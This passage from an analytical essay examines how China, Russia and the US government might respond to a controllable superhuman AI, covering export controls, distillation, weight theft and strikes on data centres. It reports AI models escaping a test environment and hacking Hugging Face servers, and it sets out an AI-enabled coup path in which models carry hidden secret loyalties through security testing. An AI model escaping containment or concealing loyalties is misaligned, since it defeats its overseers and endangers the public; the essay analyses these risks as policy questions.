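But Chinese officials do not present following as their goal, and China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country a world leader by 2030. Yang complains that Chinese researchers have grown used to "follower-style innovation" and are weaker at finding new approaches, so they have to catch up whenever the technology changes. He also lists the country's continuing dependence on foreign chips for training. China may be following for now because it is behind and has no better option.

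A fast follower would probably react calmly to an American superhuman AI as long as it expected to have one soon. Its spies would be busy, and it would have little reason to destroy what it hoped to copy. Three developments could change its mind:

- American companies might keep the system secret, leaving much less to study.
- China might steal or reproduce the system but lack enough chips to run it widely.
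- The system might speed up American research so much that China could no longer catch up.

If China is six months behind and both countries progress at the same speed, it will stay six months behind, which a follower can tolerate. If AI then triples the pace of American research but not of Chinese research, the gap grows by two months (at the old pace) each month. After half a year, China is 18 months behind and losing ground faster than it can copy American work. Chinese leaders who had planned to follow would then have to accept a large inferiority, bargain, or obstruct the American project.

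### What the Party fears

The Communist Party also worries that AI could threaten its rule. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay warning that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power and the country's political stability, according to *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (The News International, 2026). *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (Puel, 2026) treats China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

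This fear could push Chinese policy in two directions. The Party may supervise its own laboratories more tightly and let other countries discover the dangers first, which would favour following rather than leading. But a controllable superhuman AI in American hands would give the technology Chen is worried about to a government that the Party already suspects of wanting to undermine it. Fearon doubts that any AI could reprogram a country's politics, but the Party might not share his confidence. Delaney's premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment is therefore plausible, though Chen's warning is about AI in general and does not show that Chinese leaders expect this.

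Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing is less worried about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. China dismissed a wave of American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering". If Chinese officials think Americans exaggerate the dangers of AI for their own purposes, they may also discount American claims about its power, which would make them slower to panic but also slower to notice if those claims became true.

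Chinese officials answer American talk of dominance by calling for cooperation. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo, according to CCTV.com's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026) ("Xi answers the questions of the AI age with three metaphors"). Just before the conference, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xi promised people from developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

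A commentary that month on *Qiushi*'s website was more pointed. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), described how OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong blamed the American approach for placing too little emphasis on safety, and ended by urging countries to oppose anyone who puts their own security above that of others.

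According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They still expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. If Beijing's leaders think the same way, they would be very suspicious of an American offer to share or limit a superhuman AI.

China's calls for sharing AI serve its own interest while the United States is ahead, because the country in second place gains most from sharing. They would be better evidence of its intentions if Chinese companies took the lead and still released their best models. For now, China's official statements and conduct suggest that it would try to acquire a superhuman AI first and bargain through as many other countries as it could. Chinese officials have good reason not to discuss obstruction in public, so their silence is weak evidence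 that China would not attempt it.

### Qiushi's warning about an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* printed a much stronger warning than the Party press had given before, describing an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs cites Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, who considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

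Some Chinese readers take the Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, to mean a "burst" of intelligence without the runaway self-improvement that the English phrase implies. The article does not call for slower development, and readers disagree about whether it signals a change of policy or only the journal's opinion.

In February, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed the dangers of superintelligence with a commentator from the *People's Daily*. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". The *Qiushi* article later raised the same concern in a more authoritative publication.

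If China's leadership shares the journal's view, it has a reason to cooperate with Washington against uncontrolled AI. The article is much weaker evidence of how China would react to an AI that obeyed the American government, because the danger it describes is an AI with goals of its own. Belief in an intelligence explosion could even make China less patient. If a leader thinks AI can improve itself rapidly, news that the Americans have learned to control it would remove the best argument for waiting.

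### Russia can spoil but probably not win

Vladimir Putin made the best-known statement by a national leader about the AI race. On 1 September 2017 he told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He went on to say, in remarks quoted far less often, that a monopoly would be undesirable and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge with the world, as it does with nuclear technology.

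Putin warned again in 2019 about the danger of an AI monopoly. In 2023 he objected to Russian dependence on Western AI models, which he accused of ignoring Russian culture. Russia has had a national AI strategy since 2019, and in December 2024 Putin announced an AI alliance with partners from the BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil. Soon afterwards he ordered the government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that builds one of Russia's main AI models, to work more closely with China. These statements show that Putin wants AI that foreigners cannot take away, but not what he would do if a foreign power built a system that Russia could not match.

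Russia has little chance of building a superhuman AI first. Sanctions cut it off from the best chips, and the head of Sberbank has described graphics processors as the hardest equipment to replace. In 2024 the British company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in its AI index. Some Russian companies build their models on Chinese open-weight ones, so part of the country's domestic AI depends on China.

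A state in this position cannot gain much by racing, but it can affect who wins. Suppose Russian leaders value a world in which nobody has superhuman AI at 0, one in which China has it at −2 and one in which the United States has it at −6. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from an American victory to a Chinese one would then be worth 0.4 to Russia. Russia could do this by helping China or by sabotaging the United States. Sabotage that shifted 20 points would be worth 0.8, before subtracting the harm from American retaliation.

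If Moscow fears China as much as it fears the United States, it gains nothing by choosing sides and benefits only from delaying everyone. Russian leaders may fear China more than their friendly statements suggest, because the two countries share a long border and a China with superhuman AI would no longer need Russia's support. Moscow might therefore help China keep up with the United States but stop short of helping it win.

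Nuclear threats would be Russia's strongest form of obstruction. Its nuclear arsenal is the main reason other great powers have to respect it, so Russia would lose more than China if an AI could find each country's submarines and missile trucks. The nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024 lists missile defences and precision weapons among the dangers that deterrence should counter. It also allows nuclear use after an attack on state or military sites that would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate. A cyberattack on Russian command systems could meet that condition, whether or not an AI carried it out.

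A threat to use nuclear weapons because an American company had finished training a model would be much harder to believe, since Russia would be risking its own destruction to prevent a danger that might never materialise. More likely, Russia would threaten to retaliate if the AI's holder tried to disarm it, and would build more weapons that defences cannot stop, as it did with Poseidon. It could also use the threat of retaliation to demand a place in any negotiations. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump spoke of a three-way meeting with Putin and said he was "very, very confident" about the outcome, but it does not connect the proposed meeting with AI.

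The evidence about Russia is very thin, consisting of a few speeches, a doctrine written for other purposes and inferences from Russia's weakness in AI. The main war games leave Russia out, and much of the literature gives it little attention. A forecast that Russia would rather hinder its rivals than race them is based on its capabilities, because it has revealed so little about its intentions.

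### From the Beijing summit to "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May they showed interest in "guardrails" and agreed to start government talks. The Wire China lists three topics that American media had reported for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. None of these covers what would happen if one country had a controllable superhuman AI.

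The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but analysts on both sides saw limits to the new goodwill. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the summit with making AI relations more pragmatic, although competition in advanced technology was growing. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major deals and concluded that the strategic competition had not changed. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) noted that the two sides had signed nothing on AI by September.

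The first formal AI dialogue under Trump took place around the time of Xi's visit to Washington that month. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that American officials were discussing guardrails in private while Trump rejected them in public. Xi used the visit to call for AI to stay under human control. Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", and his trade representative reported "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). A day later, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

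| Meeting in 2026 | What the leaders or their governments announced on AI | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Interest in guardrails and further talks | The agenda, and any binding limits |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents | How the channel would work, and what each side must report |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum" or "joint" guardrails | What the guardrails are |

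Trump told NBC in Shenzhen on 19 November that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress AI. By 20 November he was calling the idea "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs found that China's short record of the meeting gave little further detail. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it is unclear how much the agreement Bessent described adds to that.

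In September the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". So when Trump says he and Xi discussed "SI", he may mean AI of any kind. His statement that both have a strong interest in it is poor evidence that they have discussed an AI far above human ability, let alone what either would do if the other had one.

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. If an American AI escaped a test and damaged Chinese networks, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. But the channel would help little if either country was hiding its progress or conducting sabotage, because it relies on each side to tell the truth.

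Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. The administration evidently saw no need to stop obstructing Chinese AI while it negotiated about safety, and Xi still met Trump. Rivals can cooperate on the risk of accidents while competing for the same technology. They have not yet agreed to anything that would require whichever country is ahead to give up part of its lead, open its most advanced projects to inspection, or share a superhuman AI that worked as its owner intended.

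## Conduct so far: theft, export controls and strikes on data centres

The chip limits the United States announced just before the Shenzhen meeting are part of a four-year effort to slow Chinese AI. China has responded with its own restrictions, while American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. Iran has bombed an American company's data centres. Those responsible for these acts accepted losses or risks, so the acts are better evidence than speeches of how far states will go, at least against today's AI.

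### American limits on chips and chipmaking tools

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. American allies control part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Netherlands has not let it sell them to China. Japan and the Netherlands restricted more chipmaking tools in 2023. A ban on chips works quickly, but some still get through because they are small and many companies trade in them. A ban on tools takes years to have its full effect but is harder to evade, since one of ASML's machines is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running.

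The controls have grown "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in July. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. The government is unlikely to have made that offer if it thought China was close to a decisive advantage.

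Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. The rule of November 2026 addresses this remote access by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of such chips, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

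Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule tightened control of the chips and data centres used to build advanced AI, but it also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the special category for model weights, which was the export category aimed most directly at finished AI systems.

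The announcement from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". The White House had adopted the term for AI in general two months earlier, so its use here does not show that officials expect superintelligence. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule, which suggests that senior officials considered it important.

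### Minerals, domestic chips and smuggling

China has retaliated by restricting exports of materials that other countries need. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. All three are used in electronics and weapons. China also refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and missiles. It began requiring export licences for some of them in April 2025, mainly in response to American tariffs, and announced a much broader licensing system that October.

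After Trump and Xi met at the end of October 2025, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with a rule that would have extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. A country that is behind in AI can therefore punish the leader for restrictions without attacking anything. It might use the same leverage to demand a share of a superhuman AI, though the threat would weaken if the AI helped its holder find substitutes or other supplies.

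Beijing has also pushed companies to use domestic chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series. Chinese factories make these without ASML's best machines, which limits the chips' quality and number. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. That makes sense if the government expects a long competition and wants to end its dependence on a rival. If Chinese leaders had expected the race to be decided within a year or two, they would have had good reason to buy every chip they could.

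Chinese buyers have also obtained chips that the United States does not want them to have. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied this. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer in Singapore. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

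Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But a manufacturer can obey the law and still lose track of its products after several resales. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This wide range shows how little outsiders know about the computing power available to Chinese companies.

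*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows both parties demanding tighter export restrictions. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option. Elizabeth Warren, its leading Democrat, said no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Scott wanted to stop chip exports, but even he did not suggest obstructing China's AI by force.

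Export controls have probably slowed China, but its best models are only months behind American ones, even though it has much less computing power.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can learn a lot from a rival's model without breaking into its systems. In distillation, developers ask a strong model a huge number of questions and train a weaker one on the answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distil their models in breach of their terms of use.

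In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might well reach in ordinary use, so a company has to look for patterns across many accounts to notice the copying.

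Kratsios had made a similar accusation for the White House before the May summit. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a more detailed joint advisory. They said Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies said the developers reached the models by several routes and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). They accused six Chinese companies, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

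China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress to its own efforts. The commerce ministry also called the claims groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

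Calling distillation normal is not a denial that it took place. The accusers have interests too, since American companies would like to keep out cheaper competitors. These companies can see which accounts sent the questions, but not how much the answers improved the Chinese models. The phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" means that Beijing probably knew about the copying, not that it ordered it. The copying could have been a commercial shortcut that the state had no reason to stop.

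Distillation would be of little use if the holder of a superhuman AI kept it private, because outsiders would have none of its answers to train on. China could then lose its cheapest way of keeping up just when American AI became most alarming, and would have to steal the weights or the training methods.

### Theft and the laboratories' defences

Known thefts have involved documents and conversations. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He had copied files containing them to a personal account while working with companies in China. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government and did not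 announce the theft, which *The New York Times* revealed more than a year later.

Neither thief took the weights of a leading model. Weights are harder to steal than secrets because the files are so large. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, an intruder sending out ten megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to copy them. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take nearly four months, giving the laboratory time to notice. The limit would not protect a training method that fits on a single page or in a departing employee's memory.

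RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand theft attempts that the most capable states treat as a top priority. It judged that no laboratory could reach that level yet. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its strongest model in May 2025, it said the standard did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Laboratories may have improved since, but foreign intelligence services had good reason to attempt theft if a leading laboratory did not claim it could keep out a determined state.

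A superhuman AI could help its holder find weak points in its security before an intruder did. Until the AI was ready, though, the holder would have to protect unfinished versions with ordinary defences, and an almost finished version might be well worth stealing. Good security would also give rivals more reason to use force, as Katzke and Futerman noted, because they could not steal the AI.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's cloud

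On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. An industry body quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* called the attack the first confirmed military strike on one of the giant cloud companies. The attack knocked out two of Amazon's three "availability zones" in the Emirates, which are groups of data centres kept separate so that one can fail without the others.

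Banking, payment and delivery services went down across the region. For the first day Amazon said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter whose own website also went down. The site returned after staff moved it to another AWS region and restored the missing data by hand. Several of the best-known apps also recovered quickly, but at the end of April AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to the buildings to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

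In September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline. By then, most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or data they could still reach.

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out how such centres helped the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military uses AWS, including to run Claude for some intelligence work, and news organisations reported that it had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. Nobody outside the American government knows whether the strikes interrupted any of this, but a model that can run in many places would probably have been available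 from another site.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed further attacks on Amazon in Bahrain. In April they said they were retaliating for assassinations, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. On 21 July the Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure there, in response to an American strike on an unfinished Iranian nuclear plant. Amazon and the two governments had not confirmed this when Kamiar (2026) reported it in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. Later that month, according to NDTV, the Guards said that they had destroyed another Amazon building and that it had supplied information to the American army.

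All this happened during a war that was already under way. Iran was not trying to stop Amazon or Anthropic from building a superhuman AI, and the damaged sites served ordinary businesses. Iran also did not have to fear starting a war with the United States, as China would if it bombed a data centre in peacetime. The attacks fit Fuhrmann's finding that most strikes on nuclear facilities came during wars with other causes. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, each might attack data centres simply because the other's armed forces relied on them, and set back a frontier AI project in the process.

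The strikes are also evidence on whether force can delay AI. A few drones closed some buildings for more than six months, which supports the view that data centres are easier to damage than to protect. But the effect on Amazon as a whole was small. Its cloud division had record revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and the company still planned to spend $220 billion that year, mostly on infrastructure. To stop a frontier project, an attacker would need to hit the sites with the scarcest and most concentrated computing power, and then prevent the owner from moving the work elsewhere.

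Others have responded mainly by looking for protection or for safer places to build. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, suggested that data centres in the region might need missile defences. The Emirates is considering building them underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja doubted that frontier facilities could go underground, and the Emirati plans may test this. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its expected fifth of a huge complex in Abu Dhabi more than a year after announcing that it would take space there. The danger of attack may be one reason for the delay.

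Winter-Levy called the strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and expects more as AI becomes more important. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, spoke to senior officials around the world for a study of critical infrastructure and, according to Kahn, found that hardly any had considered such dangers systematically. If he is right, governments have done little to agree on which data centres are off limits or what would happen to a state that bombed one.

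### Why there has been no known attack on a frontier project

States now routinely restrict one another's AI, and theft and copying seem common. But no publicly known physical attack was meant to stop a rival's frontier model. MAIM's proponents expect sabotage when a state bids for dominance, and such attacks might have stayed secret.

Secrecy is a poor explanation for the absence of reported bombing. Amazon could be vague about the cause of a fire for a day, but it could not hide the loss of service. Cyber sabotage is easier to hide, because training runs fail for many innocent reasons and a company that discovered an intruder might keep quiet to protect its reputation, as OpenAI did about a theft. Stuxnet had been damaging Iranian centrifuges for months before outsiders identified it in 2010.

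If each act of covert sabotage had a one in five chance of having become public by now, there would be about a 33 percent chance that five operations had all stayed secret, and about an 11 percent chance that ten had. The public record is therefore consistent with a few secret operations but makes a large campaign less likely. If the chance of exposure were only one in twenty, even ten operations would probably all have stayed secret.

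Disbelief in the stakes explains more of what governments have done openly. Washington has offered China advanced chips in return for a share of the revenue, and Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying American chips they were allowed to have. A government that expected the first superhuman AI to settle its fate within a couple of years would do neither. American and Chinese leaders may believe that AI matters enormously for wealth and military power but not that it will leave one country in charge.

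The record is weaker evidence of restraint, because neither government has had much reason to attack. China's companies are only months behind America's and can study, copy or rent much of what they need. The United States can slow China with export controls. If either country bombed the other's laboratories, it would risk war with a nuclear power for a delay that it might get more safely. We cannot tell whether they would still refrain from attacking if the safer methods stopped working.

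Some of those methods are already becoming harder to use. The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, and American companies are trying to detect distillation. If the American companies also kept their strongest systems private and secured them against spies, China would have fewer ways to catch up. It would still have its own researchers and chips and its control of rare earths, so it could race or bargain before it turned to force. But its leaders would have to choose knowing less about American progress than they do now, when anyone can subscribe to many of the leading American models and see what they do.

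## When the holder is a company: how governments respond

Private companies own the American models that foreigners can subscribe to and the stronger ones they have not released. If one of those companies built a controllable superhuman AI, the U.S. government would face a possible rival inside its borders. It could control that company far more easily than any foreign government could, if it acted in time.

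### Why a company could threaten its own government

A government can overrule a company because it controls the police, the courts and the armed forces. But to use that power, it needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to apply the law, and analysts to tell leaders what is happening. Executives who wanted to seize power would also need help, and any of their helpers could refuse or warn the authorities.

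Copies of a controllable superhuman AI could break into networks, operate weapons, collect intelligence, influence what the public reads, and handle a ministry's paperwork. A company with a few loyal staff could then begin to match the state's power to coerce, inform and govern.

Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that the plot stays secret is less than 1 percent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 20, that chance rises to about 82 percent. Real conspirators influence one another, so the figures are only illustrative.

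### How an AI-enabled coup might work

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They think a handful of people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Three developments would make this easier:

- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
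- People inside an AI project give its systems a secret loyalty, which the systems hide until they are in a position to act on it.
- A small group has exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, weapons design, persuasion and cyberattack.

The last two could give a company's executives a route to power:

1. The company's AI takes over most of its research, and the company pulls ahead of its competitors.
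2. A few executives use the best version before anyone outside knows what it can do.
3. They have it build a secret loyalty into its successors. Few engineers are still involved closely enough to notice.
4. The armed forces buy those successors, which pass their security tests.
5. Once the forces depend on them, the systems obey the executives instead of their commanders.

The executives could also use the AI to design and build their own weapons, but they would need factories, which are hard to hide. Working through the armed forces would be less visible, but it would succeed only if the military handed important functions to systems it could not properly check. Until then, the government could arrest the executives, freeze the company's money or cut off its electricity.

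A company and its government face a domestic version of the commitment problem, because the company cannot prove that it will still obey the law once it is strong enough not to. The government therefore has a reason to take control early, and a company that expects this has a reason to hide its progress.

### When the government is the danger

A president or prime minister who wanted to stay in power illegally would have an advantage over any company executive, because the armed forces already take orders from the government. The main obstacle is that people may refuse an unlawful order. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, the coup collapsed within days, partly because some troops and commanders would not attack the Russian parliament building. If a leader replaced soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him or her, those systems would not refuse in the same way.

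Davidson and his colleagues therefore want safeguards against both companies and governments. They recommend that developers make rules against using AI to seize power, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier.

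Sharing access among more organisations makes it harder for one group to seize power but gives foreign spies more places to steal the system from. A government that feared China more than a coup might therefore keep the system secret and give only a few of its own officials access, even though that would make it easier for them to seize power.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In 2026 the United States had to decide how to control powerful private AI, though the systems were much weaker than the one in the scenario. In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional cybersecurity abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), directing agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing such models. Under this system, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners",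 and would help the government choose those partners.

The review applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that was superhuman at strategy or persuasion but unremarkable at hacking might therefore not qualify.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreigners from everyone else, so it switched the models off for all its customers.

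According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials were worried about a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It complied with the directive but disagreed with it, and argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

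The legal basis was new. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The department treated remote access to a model as an export, although it had publicly advised since 2009 that remote access to software was not one. It regularly sends private letters to block particular sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no precedent for one this broad. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

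On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

The government's motives were unclear. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the two were fighting in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or trying to crush a company they disliked.

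This episode is good evidence that the American government can still make a leading AI company obey within hours, even when the company has hundreds of millions of users and thinks the order is wrong. It is weaker evidence that the government could stop a coup. The order applied only to foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could still use the models inside the company. The executives in Davidson and colleagues' argument could have continued with their plans under such an order. A company with a superhuman AI might also have more ways to resist than Anthropic had.

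### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

At the government's request, and without waiting for a similar order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said this should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis company RANE (2026). The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

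In early August the companies invited to the White House agreed to the voluntary framework, which the administration kept secret. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), models under review would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Such logs are among the more useful protections against a coup because they could reveal a small group using a powerful model for its own purposes, but these would cover only the 30-day review.

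A company can use a model internally for months before any planned release. If it used one for four months, the government might see the model only in the last month, after the AI had already helped to build its successor. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump's movement, calls these undisclosed models a loophole in national security policy. The loophole is large in this scenario because a company that wanted to seize power would have no reason to release its best system.

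### The reported request to pause codebreaking research

In December, American officials urged a faster switch to newer cryptography because Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in current encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that they had made the discoveries separately and that the standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. They had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

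*The New York Times* had reported two days earlier that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also described a request to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. He wrote that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

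The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). In their statement, the companies endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The statement did not mention a request or announce a pause, but the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models, and that they were withholding their methods.

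The cooperation over secrecy is therefore well established, but the pause remains uncertain. Either way, this is the closest case so far to a company acquiring a power that has mostly belonged to states. Two companies alarmed the NSA by making progress in codebreaking, which is the agency's own work. Officials apparently asked for restraint and urged everyone to replace vulnerable encryption faster, but did not seize the models.

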